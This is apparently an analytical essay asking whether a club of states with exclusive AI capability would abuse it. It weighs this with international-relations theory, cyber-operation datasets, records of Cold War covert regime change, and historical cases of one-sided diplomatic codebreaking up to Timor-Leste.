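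The United States used the internet to spy widely but rarely to cut other countries off. Farrell and Newman give two explanations. American law had left internet companies largely free of government direction, so Washington had few means of ordering them to exclude a country. Successive administrations also thought an open internet spread democracy and helped American business, and using it as a weapon would have undermined their demands that other governments leave it alone. In 2009 an American official asked Twitter to postpone maintenance during protests in Iran. The request caused a controversy, and the government did not publicly repeat it. In 2016 Washington gave up its contractual hold over ICANN, the body that manages internet domain names.

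The critics' assumption is therefore too strong. Control of a hub makes both effects possible, but which one a country uses depends on its laws and interests, and these can change. From 2022 the United States used export controls, a legal tool it did not have for websites, to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Its restraint over the internet seems to have had more to do with that industry than with a general reluctance to use chokepoints. Farrell and Newman expect threats from abroad to loosen such limits, though citizens may resist for fear that their government will turn the new powers on them.

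### Chokepoints in other hands

Targets respond to this kind of pressure by looking for ways around the hub. Vladimir Putin said in 2014 that the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on", because sanctions were pushing countries to reduce their dependence on the dollar. *The Weaponized World Economy* (Farrell and Newman, 2025) argues that the United States has to defend itself now that other powers have chokepoints too. Its main example, quoted in *The twilight of tech unilateralism* (Farrell, 2025), is China's dominance of the supply of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Secretary of State Marco Rubio admitted in June 2025 that China had "cornered the market", and Washington eased its own threats so that adversaries would not cripple important parts of the American economy.

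Few countries can do what China did. Edward Fishman, writing in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026, argues that the strongest leverage comes from a near-monopoly. China refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths. The United States buys only about 13% of the world's imports, so a country shut out of the American market could still sell to nearly everyone else. Abecassis and colleagues estimate the American share of AI computing at about 75%, which would fall somewhat short of a near-monopoly. A club that also included suppliers such as Taiwan and the Netherlands would come much closer.

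The rare earths episode fits the critics' argument, since the United States pressed its advantage until China could hurt it in return. Defenders can also cite the episode as a reason to doubt that an AI club would operate without a check, at least where China is concerned. But China's chokepoint gives little protection to countries that have none of their own.

### Unbalanced power

Farrell and Newman describe how states exploit particular networks. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Kenneth Waltz argues more generally that "unbalanced power, whoever wields it, is a potential danger to others." Waltz was the leading theorist of structural realism, which holds that the distribution of power among states matters more than their internal character. In his account, a dominant state may sincerely believe it is acting for peace and justice, but it defines those words to its own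 liking. With no rivals to worry about, it lets domestic politics and passing enthusiasms shape its policy.

Waltz's evidence includes a century of American conduct in Central America, in which he finds little sign of self-restraint. The United States mined Nicaraguan waters and then denied the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, which it had previously accepted. It also invaded Panama. Both happened in the 1980s, while the Soviet Union was still a rival superpower. Evidently a rival protects a weak country only if it is willing and able to act on that country's behalf.

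Even if a dominant state behaves well, Waltz expects others to worry about its future conduct and to build up their own strength or form alliances against it. He admits that his theory cannot predict when this will happen, because it describes the pressures on states and leaves out how particular governments will respond. Structures "shape and shove" but do not determine what states do. He had expected NATO to fade once the Soviet threat was gone, and he blamed his mistake on underestimating "America's folly".

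Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, offers the best-known reply. He studies the aftermath of great wars, when the winner has suddenly gained power. The winner can dominate the others, go home, or try to turn its temporary lead into an order that the others accept. To get them to accept it, the winner has to convince them that it will neither dominate nor abandon them, which it does by joining institutions that limit its own freedom as well as theirs. It gives up some immediate gains in return for rules that may outlast its lead. In such an order, Ikenberry says, institutions "limit the returns to power", much as a constitution limits what the winner of an election can do to the loser.

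Ikenberry expects democracies to be better at binding themselves, because the institutions that tie them to each other are harder to leave. He also expects a leading state to do more of this when it is further ahead, since a bigger lead gives it more to trade and gives weaker states more reason to want guarantees. Waltz's view suggests nearly the opposite. If Ikenberry is right, an AI club with an enormous lead would have an unusually good opportunity to bind itself, and outsiders would have unusually good reason to accept the bargain.

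After 1945 the United States helped create the United Nations, NATO and the Bretton Woods financial institutions when it could have imposed its will. Ikenberry (1998), in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, uses this restraint to explain why the Western alliances held together after the Soviet collapse. After the collapse, the United States led its nearest rival by a wider margin than any leading state had for three centuries, yet few countries tried to balance against it. Waltz instead thinks this was because no other great powers were left to do the balancing. He also thinks strong states keep institutions only while they are useful. The United States abandoned the Bretton Woods system in 1971, when it no longer suited American interests.

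Ikenberry has the better account of how the United States treated its allies for half a century, but it applies less well to outsiders, because the restraint he describes was strongest among the rich democracies inside the institutions. He concedes that Washington tried to bind other states while leaving itself as free as possible. Germany belonged to nearly all the relevant institutions when the United States tapped its chancellor's phone, so binding arrangements about war and trade do not necessarily cover intelligence. A leading state seeks consent because it needs others' cooperation or expects its lead to fade, and an AI club might come to believe that neither was true of itself.

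Canada, a close ally of the United States, has begun to reason in similar terms. The journalist Ezra Klein, who interviewed Farrell in February 2026, saw the idea of weaponised interdependence behind Prime Minister Mark Carney's analysis of world affairs.

### The argument applied to AI

An AI model that foreigners use over the internet works much like a hub. Their questions and documents pass through computers in another country, whose government may be able to read them or stop the service. Abecassis and colleagues see both as dangers for bridge powers. In Farrell and Newman's terms, the first is a panopticon and the second a chokepoint, and the same state holds both.

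Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* (2026) uses the term "AI coercion" for using or withholding AI systems, networks and hardware to influence another country. According to the article, most commodities are sold by many countries, but American institutions produced 40 notable AI models compared with Europe's three, and a handful of companies can grant or withdraw access to AI. It also warns that governments will press those companies into serving their foreign policy.

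The article's examples are chips, rare earths, and Elon Musk's ability to affect the war in Ukraine by switching his Starlink satellite service on or off. None involves a government withholding an AI model, though the American cut-off of June 2026 was a later case. The article's remedy resembles Ikenberry's. It recommends agreements that guarantee access, modelled on the International Energy Agency, whose members promised after the 1973 oil crisis to hold emergency reserves and act together in a shortage. It also advises countries to become the best in the world at some part of the AI supply chain, which would give each of them a small outside check, since cutting them off would hurt the state that did it.

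Farrell is sceptical for a different reason. He describes a consensus in Washington, shared by officials of both parties and by Amodei, that the United States should deny China chips, reach human-level AI first and turn that into a lasting advantage. He was less worried that America would abuse such an advantage than doubtful that it would ever get one. He argued that human-level AI was not close, which is much less persuasive given the pace of progress since then. His other argument, that states find it harder to control future technologies than officials suppose, still has force. If he is right about control, a club would face outside checks whether it wanted them or not.

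### What "reliably" would take

Critics sometimes say that exclusive capability reliably leads to abuse, but whether it does depends on how they define abuse. If abuse is any use beyond the original purpose, nearly every intelligence service has probably committed it. If it requires threats or force, the proportion is likely to be much lower.

If critics mean that more than 80% of unchecked holders eventually abuse a capability, supporting that claim by counting would take at least fourteen independent cases with no exceptions. If the true rate were 80%, fourteen holders in a row would all turn abusive about 4% of the time, which is below the 5% that researchers commonly allow for chance. Showing that the rate is above 50% would take only five such cases. But history contains few states with a capability their targets could not match, and those few influenced one another, so they are not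 independent cases. The 80% claim therefore has to rest mostly on the mechanism.

Even a 10% chance that a club will dominate them permanently may be reason enough for outsiders to oppose it. Small risks also add up over time. If a club has a 5% chance of turning abusive each year, independent of other years, it has a 64% chance of doing so within 20 years. For the same reason, a claim that abuse will come "eventually" is nearly impossible to refute, so critics who want to make a testable prediction have to attach a date to it.

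Evidence against the claim would be a long period in which a holder could have widened its uses of the capability with little effort or risk, had something to gain, and did not. The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is the obvious candidate. The United States used no more nuclear weapons in war after Nagasaki and did not force the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe. But the monopoly was still subject to checks, because the United States had few bombs and the Soviet army could have threatened Western Europe in reply.

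America's restraint over internet chokepoints is stronger evidence for the defenders, because much of what held it back was its own law and view of its interests, not outside checks. Critics could reasonably answer that domestic law is a check too. But if they find a hidden check behind every case of restraint, no evidence could count against their view.

A fairer test is to compare how the same government treats countries that can retaliate and countries that cannot. If it treats them about equally well or badly, then the lack of a check makes little difference and the critics' explanation is wrong. The United States in the 1980s offers the critics some support. It signed a treaty with Moscow that protected each side's means of watching the other, and in the same decade it mined the waters of Nicaragua. But two cases from one government do not settle the question, and Washington had other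 reasons for treating the two countries differently.

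## How often spying has led to coercion or covert action

Two cases from one government prove little, so both sides turn to larger sets of cases. Defenders of AI clubs cite records of hacking between governments, in which the target made a concession after only 2.8% of the known operations between rival states from 2000 to 2020. Critics cite what secret services did besides collecting information, above all the 64 times the United States covertly tried to replace a foreign government during the Cold War. The two figures are compatible, because most of the hackers wanted information, and a government that installs a friendly leader abroad has less need to extract concessions from him.

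### How researchers count hacking between states

The hacking figure comes from the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, in which every entry concerns a pair of states. A team led by the political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness has worked on it since 2010. *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data* (Valeriano and Maness 2018) explains how the team compiles it.

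1. The team starts from existing lists of rival states, on the reasoning that countries with a recent history of hostility are the likeliest to hack each other.
2. It looks for operations that a government carried out or approved. The target must be a government body or a private organisation of national importance, such as a power grid, a defence contractor or a major news outlet.
3. At least two verifiable sources must blame a state. Most are government intelligence reports or the technical reports that security companies publish to show off their skills.
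4. The team waits at least a calendar year before coding anything, because it can take months to establish who was responsible.
5. Outside coders check the entries. For version 1.1, 15 military officers also reviewed the more subjective judgements, including whether an operation had succeeded.

Each entry is an operation, which may include thousands of separate break-ins. The Stuxnet worm counts as one.

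The coders sort cyber operations into three types. Espionage steals information. Disruption is low-effort harassment, such as flooding a website with traffic until it fails. Degradation damages or destroys a target's networks or the equipment they control, as Stuxnet did. Version 2.0 of the dataset, which Maness, Valeriano and three colleagues announced in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, contains 433 operations from 2000 to 2020. Of these, 61% were espionage, 28% disruption and 10.7% degradation. The team also rates severity from 1, for probing a network, to 10, for mass death. A few operations were rated 5 or 6, and none higher.

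Spying was the most common activity, and even the sabotage was mostly mild, but nearly two in five operations were something other than spying. The real share of non-spying operations is probably lower, since a crashed website is easier to notice than a copied file. But the team counts as espionage some operations that the test of purpose would class as covert action, such as Russia's theft and publication of Democratic Party emails in 2016, which it gives as an example of short-term espionage. In version 2.0, 22.4% of operations had some connection to an information operation, meaning an effort to influence what people abroad believe.

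### Why the percentage keeps falling

Published figures for the rate of concessions vary a good deal. *Cyber Strategy*, a 2018 book by Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Maness, reported concessions after 5.7% of 192 operations between 2000 and 2014. Valeriano and Jensen, in a paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gave 4% of 272 for 2000 to 2016. The announcement of version 2.0 gives 2.8% of 433 for the new version and 4.5% of 266 for the previous one, which also covers 2000 to 2016.

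Converted back into cases, these are 11, 11, 12 and 12 concessions. The number of concessions has hardly changed while the number of operations has more than doubled. (The difference between 266 and 272 probably comes from later corrections.)

At the earlier rate of 4.5%, the 167 operations added in version 2.0 would have produced seven or eight more concessions, but they seem to have produced none. The dataset's creators conclude that concessions have become rarer, and they may be right. But version 2.0 rebuilt the dataset as well as updating it, and a wider search tends to find minor operations that would not make any government concede.

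This rate is a poor measure of restraint because it depends on how many minor operations the researchers find. If there were ten times as much espionage as they found, and none of the extra spying won anything, the rate would drop from 2.8% to about 0.4%, although no government would have behaved any better.

A targeted country will also care more about how often it has to give way than about the rate per operation. If each operation had an independent 2.8% chance of winning a concession, a country that faced 25 of them would have about an even chance of conceding at least once. Real operations are not independent, because many arise from the same few disputes, so the true chance is probably lower, though it would still be much higher than 2.8%.

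### Attempts and successes

In a review of the book *Cyber Strategy*, Newsome (2018) calls the 5.7% figure misleading. The book itself argues that most hackers want to steal secrets or spread false information, preferably unnoticed, and are not trying to change the target's behaviour. The rate of concessions is therefore a poor measure of their success.

A better measure would be the share of coercion attempts that succeeded. The published totals sort operations by type but don't show whether the hackers were trying to coerce anyone, so they allow only a rough upper limit. *Cyber Strategy* found that only costly and complex degradation tends to produce concessions. If all 12 concessions in version 2.0 came from its 46 or so degradation operations, degradation worked about 26% of the time. The same calculation for 2000 to 2014 gives 11 out of 25, or 44%. The true rates are lower if some of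 the concessions followed espionage or disruption. Even a success rate of 10% or 15% would not be obviously bad, since coercion by any means often fails. War on the Rocks' *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?* similarly complains that people debate coercion by hacking without asking how well other coercion works.

Failed attempts at coercion also matter to outsiders worried about an AI club, because they show that a government was willing to try. Under President Obama, the United States used hacking to sabotage North Korea's missile programme, but the programme continued and North Korea made no concession. In 2022 Iran launched destructive cyberattacks on Albania, which was hosting an Iranian opposition group. Albania expelled Iran's diplomats and considered asking NATO for help. The attack failed as coercion, but it still gave Albania reason to fear Iran. The low rate of concessions mostly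 shows that hacking is a weak tool for coercion, and is much poorer evidence about the intentions of the people who use it.

Even the number of successes depends on judgement. In 2014 North Korean hackers damaged the network of Sony Pictures, leaked its files and demanded that it drop a comedy about a plot to kill Kim Jong Un. Distributors backed out and Sony gave way, although it later released the film for download. The coders recorded a failure because the result was not what North Korea had wanted, but Newsome disputes that coding. The dataset has only a dozen successes, so recoding one case changes their number by about 8%.

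Valeriano and Jensen trace most of the 11 concessions in the 2000–2016 data to American counterespionage campaigns that lasted years and usually targeted China or Russia. All 11 also involved other kinds of pressure, such as negotiations, sanctions or military threats. For example, the United States retaliated secretly against Chinese hackers while it negotiated the 2015 understanding with China on commercial cyber theft, and China reportedly cut its hacking of American targets sharply afterwards.

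In these campaigns the United States was mostly trying to stop others from spying on it, which gives defenders some comfort. But the United States also won most of the concessions, and it has the richest intelligence agencies and the most other ways to apply pressure. That is what one would expect if hacking helps to coerce only when a much stronger state does it. Eleven cases are too few to settle the matter, and we cannot tell from them how much of the American success came from skill at hacking and how much from economic and military strength.

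### Cases missing from the data

The dataset covers only rival states, so it leaves out many of the relationships most like the one between a club and its outsiders. Germany is not a rival of the United States, nor Timor-Leste of Australia, so the team would not have looked for operations within either pair. The data include some unequal pairs, such as the United States and Iran, but only where the two were already hostile. They therefore miss cases where a strong state quietly exploits a weak one with which it has no history of conflict. They also exclude spying by satellites, human agents and bugs in cabinet rooms.

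Secrecy is another problem. Valeriano and Maness accept that they cannot observe failed break-ins or operations still under way, but they think enough comes to light to give a representative picture. They also argue that a hidden operation can hardly coerce anybody, since the target does not know about it. That is true of threats made through hacking itself, but not of threats that rely on what the hackers learned. Valeriano and Jensen define cyber espionage as an effort to shift the balance of information in a way that enables coercion. A government could read a rival's plans one year and use them to press harder in talks the next, and neither the rival nor the dataset's coders would connect the two.

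The gap is probably widest for the American record. Many of the companies and governments that expose hackers are American or allied with the United States, and they have more reason to expose Chinese and Russian operations than American ones. Maness and colleagues say that version 2.0 contains more American operations than earlier collections, but they could include only publicly attributed operations. They also acknowledge that they cannot remove the bias that comes from having American government employees involved in the project.

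The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Operations Tracker* has a similar imbalance. It lists 34 countries suspected of sponsoring operations since 2005, and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea account for 77% of the suspected operations. The 23% left for the other 30 countries seems too low if American agencies are even roughly as active as one would expect from their budgets.

Version 2.0 appears to be the newest release of the dataset, but there are several larger collections. EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents*, from a European research project, covers 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024 and includes a separate file on pairs of states. *The University of Maryland's Cyber Events Database 2.0* (Harry, Entrikin and Lucyshyn, 2026) reviews 13 collections and presents another, with 16,382 events since 2014, 74.5% of them carried out by criminals. The database classifies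 events by attacker, motive, victim and damage, but these categories don't show whether a government gave way.

A larger dataset can also be less certain. In 2018, Valeriano and Maness estimated that the Council on Foreign Relations was unsure who had carried out 74% of the operations in its tracker. Their own dataset is smaller partly because it leaves out such cases. It is still the best source on concessions, mainly because few others have tried to count them.

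### Is hacking mostly a contest between spies?

Rovner (2020), in *The Intelligence Contest in Cyberspace*, offers an explanation for the small number of concessions. He thinks hacking between states is mostly the old competition between intelligence services, carried on with new equipment. He develops the idea in a debate in the *Texas National Security Review* (Chesney, Smeets and colleagues, in *Policy Roundtable*), where he says rival services do five things:

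- collect more and better information than the other side
- exploit that information for practical gain
- undermine the other side's morale, institutions and alliances
- sabotage its intelligence capabilities
- put assets in place for collecting information in a future conflict

An intelligence contest can go on indefinitely, unlike a war, which has to end with the winner making the loser change course. Rovner thinks threats to punish spying with force are not credible, but that rival services can gradually settle on limits. During the Cold War, American and Soviet intelligence officers expected each other to use aggressive methods but came to leave each other's families alone.

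The data fit this picture fairly well. Of the 272 operations between 2000 and 2016, only 89 drew a cyber response within a year, and 54 of those responses were minor, such as defacing a website. Valeriano and Jensen add that states sometimes hack where they might otherwise have used force. After Turkey shot down a Russian warplane, for example, a wave of cyberattacks hit Turkish banks and government websites, which did less harm than missile strikes on Turkish bases would have.

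But two of Rovner's five activities, undermining institutions and sabotage, are covert action. Calling all five an intelligence contest makes it easy to assume that states tolerate covert action as they do spying, when they tolerate it much less. In *Covert Action, Espionage, and the Intelligence Contest in Cyberspace*, Poznansky (2021) accepts the idea of a contest but gives four reasons to separate espionage from covert action.

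Espionage is a means to a later end, while covert action comes much closer to being the end itself, as when Iranian hackers wiped tens of thousands of computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012. Spies hide so that the target won't shut them out, but governments hide their part in covert action for political reasons, such as misleading their own citizens, avoiding escalation or escaping blame for breaking international law. Covert action can also send a message, because the target often guesses who was behind it, whereas a spy who reveals himself loses his access. The success of covert action is easier to judge because analysts can check whether a government fell, while the value of a stolen document depends on what leaders made of it.

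Poznansky also thinks victims should respond differently to spying and covert action. Spying is hard to punish when one's own agencies do the same, so the sensible response is better security. A government can respond to covert action by exposing the culprit or sending a warning of its own. He finds the line between the two blurry in the SolarWinds case. Russian hackers, discovered in 2020, had used software made by the firm SolarWinds to enter the systems of American government agencies and hundreds of large companies. There was no evidence that they had damaged anything, but they might have gone on to sabotage if nobody had caught them.

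If Poznansky is right, defenders cannot infer from states' tolerance of one another's spying that they will show restraint in covert action. It would also be a mistake for critics to treat a large spying programme as the first stage of a sabotage programme, because governments run the two for different reasons and can have one without the other.

Michael Warner, a historian at the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, doubts that Rovner's comparison fits activity on this scale. He argues in the same debate that intelligence work used to be small because secrecy makes every operation slower and less efficient. The internet largely removed that limit for covert action. By the end of 2016 a Russian organisation, the Internet Research Agency, could reach millions of Americans through its social media accounts, and some of them passed its messages on without knowing where they came from.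 Cold War radio stations could reach whole countries, but they could not use their listeners to spread messages in this way.

Warner also points out that Congress decided in 2018 that secret military operations in cyberspace could count as traditional military activity, which exempts them from the rules for covert action. An official count of American covert actions would therefore miss some operations that look just like them.

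Countries much weaker than the leading powers get little reassurance from this debate. Rovner says he has few answers about contests in which only one side competes. Warner quotes the scholars Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay, who expect hacking to stay at the low end of conflict. They think the exceptions come mainly from powerful states using covert action, propaganda or battlefield support against militarily weaker opponents.

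Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett raise a more basic difficulty with counting concessions. They argue that states can gain a great deal in cyberspace without coercing anyone, by taking many small things that add up. A state that has already stolen the designs it wants does not need to demand them. *The Misleading Analogy of Cyberwar* (2026), a paper Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in July, describes their approach, now called persistence theory, alongside the growing evidence that hacking seldom escalates. The two fit together quite well, since a state that gains by quiet theft has good reason not to escalate. If so, a lack of coercion shows only that the state found an easier way to get what it wanted.

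Restraint may also be weakening. In *The Dynamics of Restraint*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Herrmann (2023) examined version 2.0 and concluded that rivals were less restrained after 2012 than the original researchers had found for 2001 to 2011. She thinks states choose whatever kind of hacking best serves their aims, and that fear of escalation explains less than Valeriano and Maness supposed. The severity ratings partly support her. Level-four operations make up about 27% of version 2.0, up from about 20% of the previous version, though the rebuild may account for some of that rise.

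### Overthrowing governments in secret

Hacking records begin in 2000 and cover only one tool. The best longer-term count of what intelligence agencies did beyond collecting information is in *Covert Regime Change* (2018), by the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke. She set out to list every American attempt to change a foreign government during the Cold War, using the National Archives, presidential libraries and documents declassified at her request. Covert attempts included assassination plots, sponsoring coups and secretly helping dissidents or favoured election candidates. She found 64 covert attempts and six open ones between 1947 and 1989, or about three covert attempts every two years.

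O'Rourke also asks why the United States tried to replace foreign governments. She tests her answer on three sets of cases: Albania, Ukraine and Yugoslavia in the early Cold War, Vietnam from 1954 to 1964, and the Dominican Republic under three presidents. She concludes that the motive was security, and that ideology, business interests and an overactive CIA explain much less. Washington considered replacing a government when it had a long-running policy dispute with that government and saw a plausible alternative leader. It usually acted secretly because that was cheaper, though less likely to work. O'Rourke divides the operations into offensive, preventive and hegemonic ones, the last of which aimed to keep a subordinate government subordinate.

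*Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021) discusses her results. Of the 64 covert attempts, 25 (39%) replaced the leader. Attempts were most likely to succeed against weak states that were both democracies and American allies. Over the next decade, the new governments were no less likely to have a military dispute with the United States than governments it had left alone, and they did not vote with it more often at the United Nations. Governments that survived an attempt were considerably more likely to get into such disputes. Target countries were also more likely to suffer civil war or mass killing, especially where the attempt had failed.

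This is the critics' strongest evidence, because it shows a democracy repeatedly using its secret services against weak countries. The Soviet Union, the obvious outside check, did not prevent this, and failure did little to discourage it. Ryan Grauer finds it odd that supposedly rational leaders kept trying something that so often failed. Rovner suggests that leaders may attempt operations that are unlikely to succeed if they expect to escape blame. If he is right, a tool that made success more likely or blame less likely would lead to more attempts.

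Defenders can reply that, on O'Rourke's account, these operations came from insecurity during a global rivalry rather than from superior spying, and that the United States would have had the same motive with much worse intelligence. Her data also cover only one country over one period, with no comparison to states that had good intelligence services and left other governments alone. These are fair objections to the claim that spying causes covert action. But an AI club would probably also form during a global rivalry, and its members would probably include the United States.

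### What counts as rare

The table shows how far the answer depends on the choice of what to count.

| What is counted | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking between rivals after which the target made a concession, 2000–2020 | about 12 of 433 | 2.8% |
| The same concessions, if degradation won them all | about 12 of 46 | 26% at most |
| Hacking between rivals that was not espionage, 2000–2020 | about 168 of 433 | 39% |
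| Covert American attempts to replace a government, 1947–1989 | 64 | about 3 every 2 years |
| Those attempts that replaced the leader | 25 of 64 | 39% |

Defenders are right that hacking between rivals has rarely won a visible concession, but wrong if they mean that states with powerful secret services rarely go beyond spying. Strict definitions of coercion and conquest can hide this. A coup is not coercion, because it replaces the leaders instead of making them change course, and it is not conquest if local officers carry it out. Someone could truthfully write that the United States seldom coerced or conquered anyone through its intelligence agencies and leave out all 64 of its covert attempts at regime change.

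None of these figures gives the chance that a state that spies on a weaker country will later act against it. Estimating that would require a list of every country a leading power spied on, including allies and small states without allies, and a record of what the power did to each over the following decades. The hacking data don't cover pairs of friendly states, and O'Rourke's list omits countries that the CIA watched but left alone.

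## What one-sided spying did in negotiations

The situation that most resembles an AI club facing an outsider is a negotiation in which only one government can read the other's messages. The counts of hacking and coups don't cover this situation, and nobody has built a dataset of such cases, but historians, journalists and one international court have examined a few closely. The United States read other delegations' cables at a naval conference in Washington in 1921–22, and again in San Francisco in 1945 while governments negotiated the UN Charter. Australia bugged Timor-Leste's cabinet offices in 2004, during talks on oil and gas. From 1970 American and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries.

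Some of these cases became public partly by luck. An unemployed codebreaker needed money and wrote a book, an Australian intelligence officer objected to an operation he had worked on, and journalists obtained an in-house CIA history. Cases that nobody exposed may have gone differently.

### Unfair bargaining and coercion

Suppose a small country and a large one are dividing the income from a gas field, worth 100. The small country would rather wait than accept less than 40, and the large one would let it have up to 80. If neither knows the other's limit, they might settle near 60. If the large country reads the small one's negotiating instructions, it can hold out for a deal that gives the small country 45. The small country then gets about 15 less than it would have without the spying, but it is still 5 better off than with no deal.

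Now suppose the large country threatens a blockade that would leave the small one with 10 instead of 40 if it refuses a deal. The small country might then sign for 15, which is 25 less than it would have had if the talks had never taken place.

The first deal is unfair bargaining and the second is coercion. The test is whether the stronger state makes refusal worse for the weaker one. A country whose messages are read can lose nearly everything it stood to gain from a deal, but no more, while a country that is threatened can lose things it already had. The test is imperfect because what a country can do without a deal depends partly on what the stronger state did beforehand.

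It is also hard to prove that the information mattered. Mostly it helps a negotiator refuse to compromise, and a negotiator who holds firm because he has read the other side's fallback position looks just like a stubborn one. Dates can rule out some influence, since a demand he made before the messages arrived cannot have been based on them.

### Washington, 1921–22

The main naval powers met in Washington to stop a race to build battleships. The American advantage came from a small codebreaking office in New York, paid for mainly by the State Department, which its chief, Herbert Yardley, later called the American Black Chamber. The office had broken Japan's diplomatic code shortly before the conference and, according to the U.S. Army's *Military Intelligence*, deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages in a few months.

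Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the conference by offering to scrap thirty American warships if the others cut their fleets too. He wanted the United States, Britain and Japan to keep battle fleets in the ratio 10:10:6, roughly what they already had. The Japanese delegation, led by the navy minister, Baron Kato, asked for 10:7. Under the final treaty's limits, the difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half of the largest battleships the treaty allowed.

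On 28 November Tokyo cabled its delegation to avoid a clash and listed the positions it could take, in order of preference:

1. A ratio of 10:7.
2. A ratio of 10:6.5.
3. A ratio of 10:6, if Japan could keep its new battleship *Mutsu* in place of an older ship and the powers reduced or froze their fortifications in the Pacific.
4. Hughes's original 10:6, which the delegation should avoid if possible.

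The Black Chamber deciphered this cable too, and Japan ended up with roughly the third position. In mid-December the three governments agreed that the ratio would be 10:6, that Japan would keep the *Mutsu*, and that they would build no new fortifications on certain Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines.

Markle (1985), in *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference*, compared the deciphered cables with the diplomatic record and concluded that the cables mostly confirmed what Hughes had already decided. The dates support this conclusion. Hughes proposed 10:6 on the opening day, and on 27 November, the day before Tokyo sent its list, he wrote to the American ambassador in Japan that he would stand by it. He could also have learned the most important fact from ordinary diplomacy, because the ambassador had already reported that the Japanese government badly wanted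 an agreement and was unlikely to back Kato in an extreme position.

NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021), a short official history, gives the codebreakers somewhat more credit. It calls the decrypts' importance mixed, since some arrived late and repeated what newspapers had printed, but says they helped American negotiators push Japan to the minimum it would accept. The two accounts are compatible if the decrypts made Hughes more determined without changing his aims.

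The cables may have mattered more in January, when the governments argued over which islands the freeze covered. Tokyo wanted to exempt the Bonin Islands and Amami-Oshima as part of Japan proper. From 11 January to the end of the month, its own diplomats sent at least ten cables urging it to give way. One, from Kato, set out the American and British case. When Tokyo began to yield, Hughes asked for Okinawa as well, explaining that the Senate would find it odd to leave out an island closer to the Philippines. Tokyo accepted on 28 January, asking in return that the freeze cover America's Aleutian Islands, and Hughes agreed. Nobody has shown that he asked for Okinawa because he had seen Tokyo giving way, but he was in a good position to see that the request was safe.

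A fairer comparison would be a conference where Japan could also read American messages. Kato warned Tokyo that if the talks failed, a building race would leave Japan with less than the 60% it was refusing. But two senators had privately told the American delegation that Congress would not pay for the navy's plans. If Japan had known this, it might well have held out for more. Hughes also gave up little by agreeing to freeze fortifications, because Congress would not have paid for those either.

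On the whole, the Washington Naval Conference supports the defenders of spying. Hughes did not make it worse for Japan to refuse a deal, and Japan got the promise about Guam and the Philippines that its leaders wanted most. Knowing what Japan valued probably made that trade easier to find. The conference also supports critics on a smaller point, that a country can lose something in a negotiation without ever learning why.

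Japan learned why in 1931, when Yardley published a book about the Black Chamber. He had been out of work since the State Department stopped funding it two years earlier. Japanese opinion ranged from upset to furious. Some newspapers called the practice dishonourable, while the *Japan Times* considered codebreaking normal and blamed Japan's own Foreign Office for careless ciphers. Japan left the naval treaties in 1936, but by then it had occupied Manchuria and had larger reasons for leaving than the codebreaking.

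When the naval powers met again in London in 1930, British codebreakers were reading most of the messages between the delegations and their governments, including American ones.

### San Francisco, 1945

Fifty governments sent delegates to San Francisco in April 1945 to settle the Charter of the United Nations. By then American codebreakers could read French and Latin American codes, and because the United States was the host, the delegations' cables home passed over American lines. American officials could learn in advance what many of the other governments wanted and where they might give way.

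Historians know much less about what the Americans did with these messages than about what Hughes did with the Japanese cables. Gowan, in *US UN*, calls Stephen Schlesinger's *Act of Creation* (2003) the first reasonably scholarly account of the conference, after some fifty years of silence. Schlesinger thinks the intercepts helped Washington get the organisation it wanted. He may be right, but Washington had so many other advantages that it is hard to see what the intercepts added.

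The most important decisions came before the conference. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China had drafted the plan in 1944, largely from American proposals. The journalist Stanley Meisler writes in his history *United Nations* that the other governments accepted "somewhat grudgingly" what the four had imposed.

The great powers needed little secrecy in the fight over the veto. Australia led the smaller countries' attempt to limit the veto that the permanent members of the Security Council would hold. The great powers replied openly that without the veto there would be no United Nations, and Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, tore up a copy of the draft in front of the meeting to make the point. Australia's amendment lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. This was hard bargaining but not coercion by the test above, since a government that refused would have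 been left where it already was, in a world without the organisation.

The most dangerous quarrel at the conference was with the Soviet Union, whose diplomatic cables the Americans could not yet read. President Truman settled it by sending an envoy to Stalin, who agreed that no veto could stop the Council from discussing a dispute. Reading a government's messages evidently did not stop the United States from making concessions to it. The Latin American governments, whose codes the Americans had broken, won a substantial concession in Article 51 of the Charter, which recognises a right of collective self-defence and so protected their plans for a regional pact.

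The case gives defenders some support, because the intercepts probably only sharpened a position that the United States would have won anyway. It fits less well with Ikenberry's argument that the United States restrained itself after the war by joining institutions. The United States was reading its partners' messages while it designed one of the most important of those institutions, so the restraint he describes did not extend to intelligence even at the beginning.

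### Timor-Leste

Timor-Leste was poor and had recently emerged from Indonesian occupation when it became independent in May 2002. It and Australia disputed the rights to Greater Sunrise, a large gas field under the sea between them. Two months before independence, Australia had withdrawn disputes over sea boundaries from the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), so Timor-Leste could not sue Australia there over the boundary.

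The first arrangements assigned about 20% of the Greater Sunrise field to an area where Timor-Leste received 90% of the income and Australia 10%, and the rest of the field to Australia. That gave Timor-Leste about 18% of the field's revenue. In 2006 the two governments signed a further treaty that split the revenue equally and put off any claim to a permanent boundary for fifty years. During the talks on that treaty, Australian intelligence officers hid listening devices in the cabinet offices in Dili, under cover of an aid project to renovate the offices.

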